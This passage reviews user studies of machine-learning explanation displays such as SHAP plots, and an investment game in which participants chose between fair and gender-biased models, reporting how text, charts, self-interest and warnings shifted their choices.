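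Kaufman and colleagues do not say whether participants saw the tools' names. The labels in their example SHAP plots include "base value" and "prediction" but not "SHAP". The names would probably have meant little to most of these participants, and each person saw only one display. The study therefore can't show whether SHAP's reputation affects trust. If the names were visible, any effect they had would be mixed with the effects of the designs.

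The researchers did not ask how attractive the displays were either, but they did ask which parts were useful. For understanding the model, 186 people named colour as one of the most helpful parts and 31 named it as one of the least helpful. For the base value, the starting point of a SHAP plot, the numbers were 16 and 52. Some people found SHAP's colours confusing because red marks contributions that raise the prediction. These answers concern clarity, and a clear plot is not necessarily an attractive one. The preference for simple cues may be specific to beginners, since the experts in the Titanic study liked denser plots.

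### The team's earlier investment game

An earlier study by several of the same researchers measured trust by people's choices instead of their ratings. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked people to invest with one of two models. In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to both men and women, while the biased model returned 40% to men and 80% to women. The biased model had the higher average return, so participants could have chosen it for profit rather than because they missed the bias. Their pay did not depend on their choices.

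In the first experiment, 1,326 participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that printed numbers make it easier to work out the gap between men and women, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. This is consistent with the later finding that explicit values helped people notice bias in CP plots.

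Text had no advantage in a second experiment with 410 people, where the figures were 41.0% for text and 42.7% for charts. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments are not comparable because the second used only two levels of bias. If they are right, the benefit of text depends on the particular returns people see. Changing the colours of the bars or turning them sideways made little difference in the second experiment. This is some evidence against a strong effect of appearance, although the researchers did not design the charts to vary in attractiveness.

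As in the 2025 study, self-interest strongly affected people's choices. When people invested for themselves and the biased model favoured their own gender, few picked the fair one (17.3% of the men and 26.1% of the women). When the biased model put their gender at a disadvantage, the figures rose to 49.6% and 68.5%.

In a third experiment, with 209 people, the researchers put a warning that the model was "unfair to a specific gender" above one of the bar charts. Without a warning, people chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the warning was above the biased model's chart and fell to 25.4% when it was above the fair model's chart. The chart under the false warning showed equal returns for men and women, so anyone who compared the two bars could have seen that the warning was wrong.
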